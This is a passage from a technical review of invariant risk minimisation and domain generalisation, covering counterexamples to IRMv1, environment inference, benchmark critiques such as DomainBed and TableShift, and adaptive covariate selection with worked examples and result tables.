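If there are d spurious features with noise of variance 1, and d is large, almost all the examples with a given label in one environment lie about √d from their mean. The construction therefore places a ball of radius about 1.22√d around each of these means. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier uses the weights that ERM would give them.

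At most a fraction e^(−d/32) of the training examples fall outside the balls. With d = 1,000 spurious features, that is less than one in a trillion, so the IRMv1 penalty is practically zero and no realistic dataset would expose the problem. But if the means in a new environment are far enough from all the training means, nearly every new example falls outside the balls, where the model makes the same predictions as ERM. If the spurious features also reverse strongly enough, the model is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar failures for REx and other alternatives.

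They conclude that IRM needs training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should do well too. The construction alone doesn't fully support that conclusion. The proof shows that a bad solution with an almost perfect objective exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. The construction also requires the model to tell from a single input whether it came from a familiar environment. This is impossible in Coloured MNIST, because every combination of digit and colour occurs in every environment. Kamath and colleagues also note that the environments in the construction barely overlap, and cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

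### Non-invariant predictors that pass the test

IRMv1 tests only whether multiplying all the scores by one number would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can pass this test in every environment without being invariant.

Two bits replace each image, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. The labels are +1 and −1. The shape bit indicates the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit indicates the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

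Let a be the model's prediction when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b its prediction when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. The predictions for the opposite cases are −a and −b. The invariant solution uses only shape and has a = b = 0.8. But the slopes are also zero in every environment for a model with a of about 0.956 and b of about 0.294, whose predictions depend on colour.

In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when both bits indicate +1, so a is slightly too high. When only shape indicates +1, the average is 0.385, so b is too low. Scaling all the predictions up would improve one and worsen the other, and the model passes because these two effects cancel exactly. In the test environment, the average label is zero when both bits indicate +1, but the model predicts 0.956.

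Adding more environments doesn't help if they differ only in how reliable colour is. The condition for a zero slope is linear in colour's error rate, so a predictor that meets it at two different rates meets it at all of them.

| Predictor | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
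| IRM with the linear test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training with the linear version of IRM leads to the non-invariant solution, because that solution has a lower training loss. The resulting predictor does worse than ERM in the test environment, but only in its confidence. All three trained predictors give the same yes/no answers, which depend on shape and are right 90% of the time in every environment.

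This failure can't happen in the original Coloured MNIST, where the shape error rate α is 25%. The extra solutions must satisfy a² + b² = 1 and a + b = 1/(1 − 2α), which is possible only if α is below about 15%. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the problematic error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage and did about as well as ERM. It did more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately.

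Even exact IRM can select a poor predictor if more than one is invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that each have a stable relationship to the label. One is more informative in the training environments but less informative in some new ones. IRM selects it because it has lower training loss, although the other feature performs better in the worst case.

### Errors from limited samples

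All these arguments assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, even an invariant relationship will look slightly different in each environment, so exact constraints may rule out every useful model. Kamath and colleagues show this in a version of the two-bit problem with three training environments. After they shifted the error rates by at most 0.005, zero was the only prediction that met the constraints. With 7,500 images per environment, sampling error of that size is typical for the error rate of shape.

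A finite λ in IRMv1 avoids this by tolerating small violations, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. If λ is too small, the model keeps using colour, and if it is too large, the penalty fits the noise. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues analysed a version of IRM with an explicit tolerance. According to Kamath and colleagues, the analysis bounds the number of examples needed for the trained model's loss in new environments to approach what the same method would achieve with unlimited data. It doesn't remove the failures that occur even with unlimited data.

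### Training data without environment labels

Often nobody recorded which environment the examples came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose to infer a useful split from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Their method (EIIL) has three steps:

1. Train a reference classifier Φ̃, for example with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Split the training data so that the reference classifier violates invariance as much as possible.
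3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using a method such as IRMv1 or group DRO.

The second step turns IRMv1's penalty around. Instead of choosing a model to make the slopes small, it chooses environments to make them large. Each example i gets a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, and the method maximises the size of the slope, at w = 1, of

(1/N) Σ q_i(e) ℓ(w·Φ̃(x_i), y_i).

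On Coloured MNIST, the ERM classifier relies mainly on colour. For a classifier that uses only colour, the split that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then gives the correct label for every image in the first environment and none in the second, while shape gives the correct label for 75% of images in both. Colour's accuracy differs much more between these environments than between the original ones. Creager and colleagues report that IRM did better on the test environment with inferred environments than with the original ones. EIIL also improved worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, by 18% on Waterbirds and by an unstated amount on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments.

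These results require the reference classifier to rely on the spurious feature. If it relied on shape, the method would separate the images whose shape matches the label from the others, and the final model would learn to ignore shape. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires either knowing the spurious feature or having a reference model that extracts it.

No algorithm can remove this dependence altogether. In the pooled Coloured MNIST training data, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, and their errors are independent given the label. In a hypothetical second world, colour is right 85% of the time in every environment, while shape is right 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If each environment contributes the same number of images, the pooled data have the same distribution in both worlds. But the invariant rule uses shape in the original world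 and colour in the second. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data can't distinguish the two worlds, so any rule it uses to choose between shape and colour must be wrong in one of them. To choose correctly, it needs outside information, such as environment labels or an assumption that ERM relies on the wrong feature.

Developers can also supply this information by deciding which features describe the setting. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the columns of industrial data tables into invariant and domain-specific ones. They use k-means to group the examples by domain-specific features, then merge any group that is too small into the nearest one. They penalise differences in loss between the groups while training an encoder. Some datasets record operating conditions that can define the groups directly, but for others, such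 as the Scania truck data, the method has to find a substitute.

The features determine these groups, so a model could always recognise an example's group from the input. EIIL's groups also depend on the label, which lets them isolate the examples where a feature points to the wrong label, as groups based only on features can't. Cao and colleagues assume that P(Y | X) is the same everywhere, in which case the best predictor using all the features is already invariant. Their penalty may still help a model with limited capacity or data by evening out its errors. But a flexible model that can recognise the groups can also behave differently in each, which Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction exploits.

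### Repairing the penalty

A large network can also get a small IRMv1 penalty while relying on spurious features, by memorising its training data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the total training risk is at most δ, then in every environment the squared slope that IRMv1 penalises is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. Intuitively, a smooth loss that can't go below zero can't be steep when it is already close to zero.

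Their repair applies REx's idea to the penalty instead of the risk. It squares the slope for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so it can be extrapolated with negative weights. One version minimises the worst extrapolated penalty, and the other adds the variance of the penalty across environments.

The new penalty penalises even invariant predictors when the labels are noisy. For the shape rule in Coloured MNIST, which predicts 0.5 or −0.5, the average squared slope is about 0.19, while IRMv1's penalty is zero. The repaired methods therefore also discourage confident predictions, which may partly explain why they usually improved calibration.

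In simulations with two similar training environments, the worst-case version reduced the mean squared error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. When the environments were even more similar, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is slightly more than the error of 1 that would result from setting all the causal weights to zero.

Yoshida and Slavakis also trained an image network, ResNet-18, on four datasets. Two have artificial colours. The other two are PACS, which mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, and VLCS, which combines several photograph collections. The table gives test accuracy.

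| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% | 68.2% |
| IRMv1, variance version | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| IRMv1, worst-case version | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The variance version raised IRMv1's average by 1.1 points, mostly through a gain on Coloured MNIST. It also raised the averages of two newer variants of IRM, from 68.8% to 69.5% and from 64.2% to 65.7%. The large advantage over ERM came almost entirely from the two datasets with artificial colours. On PACS, ERM had the highest accuracy, but its lead over the variance version was small compared with the variation between that version's training runs.

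## Do models built for invariance predict better on new data?

ERM's small lead on PACS fits a pattern that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in a much larger comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They suspected that published gains over ERM came partly from unequal conditions, such as different networks and amounts of tuning, so they built DomainBed, a software package that runs every method under the same conditions.

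### The DomainBed comparison

DomainBed began with seven image datasets. Two use coloured or rotated digits. In PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are mostly styles or collections of pictures, and in Terra Incognita they are wildlife cameras in different places. The nine methods were ERM, IRM, group DRO and six others, four of which make the network's features similar across environments.

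The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. For each method and hidden environment they tried 20 random settings, then chose one. They ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. They compared three rules for choosing the settings:

1. Hold out 20% of the examples from each training environment, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
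2. Leave out each training environment in turn, train on the others and test on the one left out. Choose the settings with the highest average accuracy, then retrain on all the training environments.
3. Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test environment. This "oracle" rule breaks the terms of the problem, so it serves only as a reference.

The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the methods. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, and the MMD method matches their whole distributions.

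| Method | Held-out examples | Left-out environment | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's small lead under the oracle rule comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM.

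DomainBed's ERM also beat the best published results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). Augmentation is itself a way to teach invariance, because a model can't rely on a property that changes at random. In this comparison, then, the specialised objectives added little to a well-made baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow that some of the older methods might beat ERM if they got the same improvements.

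### Choosing a model without data from the new environment

Every invariance method has settings, such as the penalty weight λ, that control how far it departs from ERM. Coloured MNIST shows why these are hard to choose when the hidden environment is the reversed one. The colour rule beats the shape rule on held-out examples from the two training environments, so a developer using the first selection rule could train an excellent shape model and then discard it for a colour model. Leaving out a training environment doesn't help, because the colour rule also does better in the one left out.

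Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings, because that choice, like fitting the model, requires an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones.

The average for Coloured MNIST also combines very uneven results. When the hidden environment is one of the two where colour usually matches the label, the training data include the reversed environment, where colour usually contradicts it. Colour is then right at most half the time in training, so ERM can reach a lower training error by using shape. Accuracies of 75%, 75% and 10% would average 53%, close to the 52.0% that ERM scored with the first selection rule. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to test this. The reversed environment remained much harder than the others when colour usually matched the label in the added environment, but the gap mostly closed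 when colour usually contradicted the label there.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, defend the second selection rule, which chooses the model by its accuracy in a left-out environment. They assume that environments are random draws from a population. Under that assumption, accuracy in a left-out environment is a fair estimate of accuracy in a new one, while accuracy on new examples from familiar environments is too optimistic. In their experiments with linear models on pretrained features, whose complexity they could tune precisely, leaving out environments worked better than holding out examples from familiar ones. The best models for new environments were also simpler than the best models for familiar environments.

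DomainBed had favoured the first rule, but about four-fifths of that rule's advantage for ERM came from Coloured MNIST, whose reversed environment does not resemble a random draw from the same population as the others. Li and colleagues support their argument with a bound on the expected loss in new environments, but the bound is too loose to settle the matter. For a loss between 0 and 1, one of its terms is 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of training environments and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With three environments and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 2.35, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 1.

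A validation environment may also differ from the test environment in ways that make validation accuracy a poor predictor of test accuracy. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) trained models on tissue images from three of the five hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset, using the fourth for validation and the fifth for testing. Accuracy at the validation hospital had almost no correlation with accuracy at the test hospital.

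### Comparisons with pretrained models

DomainBed's larger networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a new environment that also consists of photographs may not be very new to them.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for this leakage by comparing two ways of using a pretrained ResNet-50. One trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features alone. The other fine-tunes the whole network, so it learns more from the benchmark's own training environments. These are the accuracies on PACS:

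| Hidden environment | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Learning more from the training environments made no difference for photographs but helped a lot for sketches. On Office-Home, training only the last layer was better on average, by 67.9% to 65.5%. This advantage disappeared with weights from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. The advantage doesn't prove leakage, because fine-tuning can also damage useful features. But it was usually larger when the test images resembled ImageNet, as we would expect if leakage were part of the cause.

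Yu and colleagues recommend starting from self-supervised weights or training from scratch. They also recommend testing each model in several new environments, because settings that happen to suit one environment are less likely to suit all of them. In one set of three environments from NICO++, a dataset of objects against different backgrounds, choosing settings separately for each environment using its own test data raised average accuracy by 1.26 points. The gain was 0.72 points when all three had to share the same settings. The ranking of ten methods changed under the revised protocol, so the choice of starting weights and test procedure can affect which method appears best.

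In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) still describe the older methods as failing to beat ERM consistently. They report much larger gains from ensembles, including SWAD, which averages a network's weights from different points in training. This gives one model for every environment, but doesn't require anyone to specify what should stay invariant.

Pretraining on far more data hasn't stopped models from relying on spurious features either. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of these features for models that answer questions about images, starting from mistakes GPT-4o made on existing tests. Leakage is also harder to rule out for models trained on much of the web, because almost any public photograph could have been in their training data.

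### Tables of records

Image benchmarks often change the style of a picture, but hospitals and banks mostly use tables of records, in which the relations between variables can change. TableShift (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark of 15 yes/no prediction tasks from areas such as healthcare, finance and education, each with a shift between training and test data. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally more accurate on shifted data too. Some robust training methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, but they also lowered accuracy on familiar data.

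A narrower gap between accuracy on the original data and on new data does not necessarily mean a model predicts better. A model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 75% has a larger gap than one that falls from 78% to 74%, but it is more accurate on both. TableShift also found that the gap was closely related to changes in label frequency. Removing spurious features does not by itself correct for such changes, as with the earlier pneumonia classifier.

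Nastl and Hardt tested the causal argument for invariance more directly in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). On 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they compared predictors that used only the features that plausibly cause the outcome with predictors that used all the features. The predictors that used all the features were more accurate on every task, in both familiar and new environments. Restricting the features also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between familiar and new environments.

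Causal methods designed for new environments did no better than ordinary predictors trained on the same causal features. Algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better. The main findings held up in checks for mistakes in deciding which features were causal.

These results are the strongest evidence here against restricting a model to causal features by default. The similar falls in accuracy are weaker evidence than the lower accuracy itself, because an invariant model can do worse in an environment that has more hard cases. The restricted models may also have excluded useful proxies for unobserved causes. The results also don't cover cases where a spurious association reverses, which is what invariance is supposed to protect against.

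### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that in most popular benchmarks, spurious features remain useful in the test environment. A model that ignores those features will therefore do worse than one trained with ERM, whatever the merits of invariance. An earlier paper led by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a benchmark to reward invariance, the spurious association must reverse in the test environment or become weak enough compared with the noise.

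Coloured MNIST illustrates how far a predictor's accuracy must fall before ignoring it helps, at least when choosing between two simple rules. Predicting the label from colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data, while predicting it from shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. If colour is right 80% of the time in the test environment, its association with the label has changed, but the colour rule still predicts better than the shape rule. Ignoring colour improves test accuracy only if colour is right less than 75% of the time.

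The criterion also explains a pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data. Consider models that follow colour on a share w of the images and shape on the rest. If colour is right a share c of the time in the test environment, then

training accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10w and test accuracy = 0.75 + (c − 0.75)w.

With c = 0.80, training and test accuracy both rise as w rises. With c = 0.10, training accuracy rises by 10 points as w goes from 0 to 1, while test accuracy falls by 65 points. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that when a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, there should be no strong positive correlation between the two accuracies. They checked the leading datasets and found a strong positive correlation in most of them.

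However, the pattern depends on which models the researcher compares. Suppose colour is right 60% of the time in the test environment. A weak model that uses only shape might score 60% in both training and test. A better model that follows colour on half of the images and reads shape with 75% accuracy on the rest would score 80% in training and 67.5% in the test. The better model is more accurate in both environments, even though using colour lowers its test accuracy by 7.5 points. A positive correlation between training and test accuracy is therefore a good reason to examine a benchmark more closely, but a mixture of strong and weak models can produce one by itself.

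Average accuracy on a mixed test set can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. The method found such subsets, sometimes containing more than half of the standard test set. Because a search can find some reversals by chance, a good check is whether they also appear in models that weren't used in the search. The selected examples share recognisable features, which is some evidence that the subsets are more than noise.

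The two sides mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about what a benchmark is for. If the shifts in ordinary use resemble those in DomainBed and the tabular studies, ERM's success there makes it a sensible default. But those benchmarks don't measure how much damage a reversed association would do, and someone building a hospital triage system may care more about that than about average accuracy.

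### Benchmarks that disagree with each other

Some benchmarks are built around a known spurious feature, and they score methods by worst-group accuracy. They don't agree about which methods work. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

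- ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must rank methods similarly to other benchmarks in which the spurious feature causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model with ERM and another that gives more weight to examples from small groups. Their statistic is

K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM model)].

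A large K means that discouraging use of the spurious feature makes the model much better at explaining the worst group's labels. K was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious feature probably isn't the main difficulty there. That would explain why the results on Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree.

ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of photographs, failed all three requirements. MultiNLI, the dataset on which Veitch and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy, met two but not the third, agreement with similar benchmarks. Their improvement is real, but it is weak evidence of which method will work elsewhere.

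Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners compute K for their own data and use the best method from the benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, this did at least as well as both of two ways of choosing a method by its average score. The gains could be small. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.65% with the conventional choice to 59.25%. The approach also needs group labels, so it can't help with a spurious feature that nobody has identified.

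### When ERM comes close to an invariant predictor

ERM can also perform well because of the training environments used. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM approaches an invariant predictor when those environments differ enough. They trained models on two versions of Coloured MNIST and tested them in the usual environment, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. Colour did not match the label in 10% of images in one training environment, and in either 20% or 50% of images in the other, depending on the version.

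| Colour disagrees with the label in training | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy | Change in ERM's accuracy after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 28.3% | 15.2% | 54.7 points |
| 10% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% | 32.7 points |

The last column shows a stress test in which the researchers swapped the colours of images from the first training environment. ERM relied less on colour when the environments differed more, but it still scored far below the 75% that a perfect shape rule would achieve. IRM gained even more from the larger difference.

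Much of the improvement comes from colour being less reliable in the pooled training images. With disagreement rates of 10% and 50%, colour is right on only 70% of them, so shape is now the better single predictor. ERM should switch from preferring colour to preferring shape once the second rate passes 40%. Its preference depends on how useful colour is in the pooled data, which need not depend on how much the environments differ.

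In Zheng and Teng's regression example, which has the same structure, one feature causes the outcome and a spurious feature equals the outcome plus noise. If the outcome's noise has variance b and the spurious feature's noise has average variance c across environments, the best pooled regression gives the spurious feature a weight of b/(b + c). When b = 1, the weight is 1/3 for three environments with variances of 1, 2 and 3, and about 0.06 for 30 environments with variances from 1 to 30. A single environment with a variance of 15.5 would give the same weight as those 30, because the weight depends on the average variance and not on the number of environments.

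Collecting data from places where a shortcut fails can provide some of the benefit of an invariance penalty. Zheng and Teng tested only on synthetic data, and acknowledge that developers usually don't know how large the shift in their data is.

### Finding the source of a failure

A low test score doesn't show whether a model learned the wrong features or used good features badly. Galstyan and colleagues separate these possibilities by treating a network as a set of features with a simple classifier on top. They measure four errors:

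1. The model's error in the training environments.
2. The error in the new environments of the best classifier for those environments, using the same features.
3. The error in the new environments of a single classifier fitted to the old and new environments together.
4. The original model's error in the new environments.

Suppose these error rates are 5%, 12%, 15% and 30%. The model misclassifies 5% of its training data. Another 7 points of error arise because its features don't separate the new examples well, and 3 more because no single classifier suits both the old and new environments. The last 15 points arise because training didn't choose the best classifier available for those features. The diagnosis needs labelled data from the new environments, so it can only explain failures after they happen.

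Results differed between datasets. On a variant of Coloured MNIST, most methods produced features that were similar across the training environments but not in new ones, and their error in new environments was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that penalised any statistical dependence between the features and the environment. With the right penalty strength, its test error fell to 9%, the same as its training error.

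On Camelyon17, the largest problem for the better models was that their features separated healthy tissue from tumours poorly at new hospitals. As the features became more alike across hospitals, they also became less useful. The researchers therefore took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only the classifier. This reduced ERM's test error to 7.7%, from 28.7% with a network trained from scratch. IRM and group DRO did no better on the same frozen features, with errors of 8.1% and 7.8%. Leakage is unlikely to explain the gain, because ImageNet's photographs look nothing like lymph node slides.

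Vuong and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such losses. A penalty may remove information about the stable features, which no classifier can then recover. They argue that ensembles do better because ensembling helps a model keep this information.

### What a benchmark must contain

A comparison can count as evidence for or against invariance only if the benchmark and the procedure have certain properties:

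- The spurious feature must help in the training environments and be weak or reversed enough in the test environment that relying on it lowers accuracy.
- The training environments must differ in how reliable that feature is.
- Stable features must still predict the label well in the test environment. A reference model shows how well, as ERM on greyscale images does for Coloured MNIST.
- Researchers must choose all settings without data from the test environment, by a rule they state beforehand, and give every method the same network, augmentation and amount of tuning.
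- The pretrained weights must not already contain what the test environment is meant to withhold.

Developers can meet the first of these requirements artificially, as in Coloured MNIST, but success there may not carry over to real data. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change an association.

If an invariance method loses to ERM on a benchmark with all of these properties, that is evidence against the method. It is also evidence against invariance itself only if the model had stopped using the spurious feature, which a stress test such as recolouring can check.

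## When is it better to adapt to the environment than to ignore it?

Nastl and Hardt's causal predictors may have lost accuracy because they excluded useful proxies, which are features that stand in for unobserved causes. A proxy can stop being useful when the environment changes, so Zuo and Wang's environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS) determines for each environment whether to use it.

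### When a proxy helps

Their main example has two causes of an outcome Y, only one of which appears in the data:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y and X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X.

The model can use C₂ and X but not C₁. Without any shift, C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X has no effect on Y, but X + C₂ equals C₁ + ε_X, which is a noisy measurement of the missing cause. A sensible predictor is therefore C₂ + b(X + C₂), where b is the coefficient of X. Its error is

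Y − C₂ − b(X + C₂) = (1 − b)C₁ − bε_X + ε_Y.

If ε_X has variance q, the mean squared error is (1 − b)² + b²q + 1. Leaving X out amounts to setting b to zero, which gives an error of 2. Keeping X is better as long as

(1 − b)² + b²q < 1, which means q < 2/b − 1.

Least squares gives b = 0.5 if the training environments have no shifts, so X is worth keeping until its noise variance exceeds 3. The table shows the errors for three noise levels. The last column uses the best coefficient for each level, 1/(1 + q).

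| Noise variance of X | Error without X | Error with b = 0.5 | Error with the best b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 (b = 0.5) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 (b = 0.25) |
| 9 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.9 (b = 0.1) |

A noisy proxy is still slightly useful if the model can reduce its coefficient enough. Dropping the proxy is cruder, but it avoids most of the damage.

Other shifts have different effects. Extra variation in C₂ changes neither error, because C₂ cancels out of both. If the mean of C₁ rises by 2, the error without X rises from 2 to 6, while the error with b = 0.5 rises only from 1.5 to 2.5, so the proxy becomes more useful. However, as in the earlier drug example, no subset of the observed features is invariant under this shift, so a method that requires invariance would have to predict the overall average of Y.

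The example also shows the trade-off between stability and average accuracy that Subbaswamy and colleagues describe. Suppose q is 1 in most environments and 9 in the rest, which are the noisy ones. If fewer than a quarter of environments are noisy, always keeping X gives a lower average error than always dropping it, but the error in the noisy environments is 3.5 instead of 2. At exactly a quarter, both rules average 2, while a system that detected the noisy environments and dropped X only there would average about 1.63.

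Adding a variable is sometimes a better remedy than dropping one. In the asthma and pneumonia example, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that if the records had included intensive care admission, a model using both admission and asthma would have been stable under changes in admission policy.

### Learning when to drop the proxy

EACS learns from several labelled training environments:

1. For each subset of the features, fit one predictor to the pooled data from all the environments.
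2. Summarise the inputs in each environment without using the labels, for example by their variances and correlations. Also measure each predictor's error there.
3. Train a gate to choose a predictor from the summary. This gate is a router that makes one decision for a whole environment.

The gate gives each subset S a weight g_S(uₑ), where uₑ is the summary of environment e and the weights add up to 1. Training minimises

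(1/m) Σₑ Σ_S g_S(uₑ) Rₑ(S),

where m is the number of training environments and Rₑ(S) is the error of the predictor for S in environment e. Choosing the second-best subset therefore costs little if it is almost as good as the best. In a new environment, the system computes the summary from a batch of unlabelled inputs, and the gate either picks one predictor or averages them using its weights.

In the example, the variance of X minus the variance of C₂ is 1 + q, as long as the variance of C₁ stays at 1. With b = 0.5, the gate could drop X when this difference exceeds 4.

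Zuo and Wang tested a small decision tree as the gate in simulations that shifted the mean of C₁ or added noise to C₂ or X. The average error was 2.11 with EACS, 2.29 when the model always used both features and 3.38 when it used only C₂. EACS did just as well when the training shifts were half as large as the largest test shifts. Without any shifts in training, it could not learn when to drop X, and its error was 2.42, the same as when the model always used both features.

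The gate can also increase error when training data are scarce and noisy. With five training environments for each type of shift and much noisier outcomes, EACS had an error of 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always using both features. In theory, if environments are random draws from one population, EACS comes close to the best gate available to it as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. But the bound on the remaining gap is loose, since with 60 environments and 95% confidence, one of its terms alone is about a third of the largest possible loss.

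### Shifts that look the same

Some shifts leave the gate with no way to choose correctly. Suppose one environment adds noise with variance 8 to C₁, and another adds the same noise to X. In both, X has variance 11, C₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is −1. Since everything is Gaussian and has mean zero, the inputs have exactly the same distribution in the two environments, however many of them the system collects. These are the errors with b = 0.5:

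| Source of the extra noise | Error with X | Error without X |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 3.5 | 10 |
| X | 3.5 | 2 |

Extra variation in C₁ also moves Y, so X becomes more informative, whereas extra variation in X alone is measurement noise. A rule that uses only unlabelled inputs must make the same choice in both environments, so it is wrong in one of them. This applies to any adaptive method, including one that adjusts every coefficient.

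Shifts in the mean can cause the same problem. A rise of 4 in C₁ and a faulty instrument that adds 4 to X look identical in the inputs. Keeping X gives an error of 5.5 in both cases, while dropping it gives 18 when C₁ has risen and 2 when the instrument is faulty.

Zuo and Wang also prove that a condition rules out this ambiguity in linear models whose environments differ by mean shifts and added noise. The condition is that any two shifts that change the means and covariances of the inputs in the same way also have the same effect on the mean of Y and its covariances with the inputs. The means and covariances of the inputs are then enough to identify the best subset. Unlabelled data can't confirm this condition, so the analyst has to know which kinds of shift are plausible. A small labelled sample from the new environment would often be enough to identify the best subset. In the table, for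 example, the predictor without X has an error of 10 in one environment and 2 in the other.

### Results on real data

Zuo and Wang compared EACS with fixed predictors and with a linear predictor whose every coefficient can change with the summary. They call the latter a contextual predictor. If W is the vector of features and u the summary, it predicts

a + βᵀW + γᵀu + WᵀBu,

where the matrix B determines how the coefficients of the features depend on the summary.

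The first dataset records hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., during 2011 and 2012. The task was to predict a transformed rental count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Each of 730 days was an environment, and the researchers held out one block of 146 consecutive days at a time. The second dataset contains census records from the American states and Puerto Rico. Each of these places was an environment, and the task was to predict the logarithm of income. The table gives mean squared errors.

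| Method | Bicycle rentals | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Too slow to run |

On the rental data, the error of EACS was about 4% lower than that of least squares, and the error of the contextual predictor was 13% lower. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset in any of the five runs, so it predicted the average every time.

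The rental result gives only limited support for choosing features, because in all five runs tuning selected the version of EACS that averages the 16 subset predictors instead of picking one. The adaptive methods also had more information, because their summaries covered the whole day's weather while least squares used only the current hour's. Some of their advantage may come from knowing how warm the day was overall, for example. Using the same summary in practice would require a weather forecast, since the morning's prediction depends partly on the evening's weather.

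On the census data, the largest difference in the table is about 0.003, while average errors varied by about 0.02 between groups of held-out states. For these results, a neural network learned the summaries along with the predictor. With a fixed summary made up of averages, standard deviations and the share of people in each category, EACS had an error of 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.1792.

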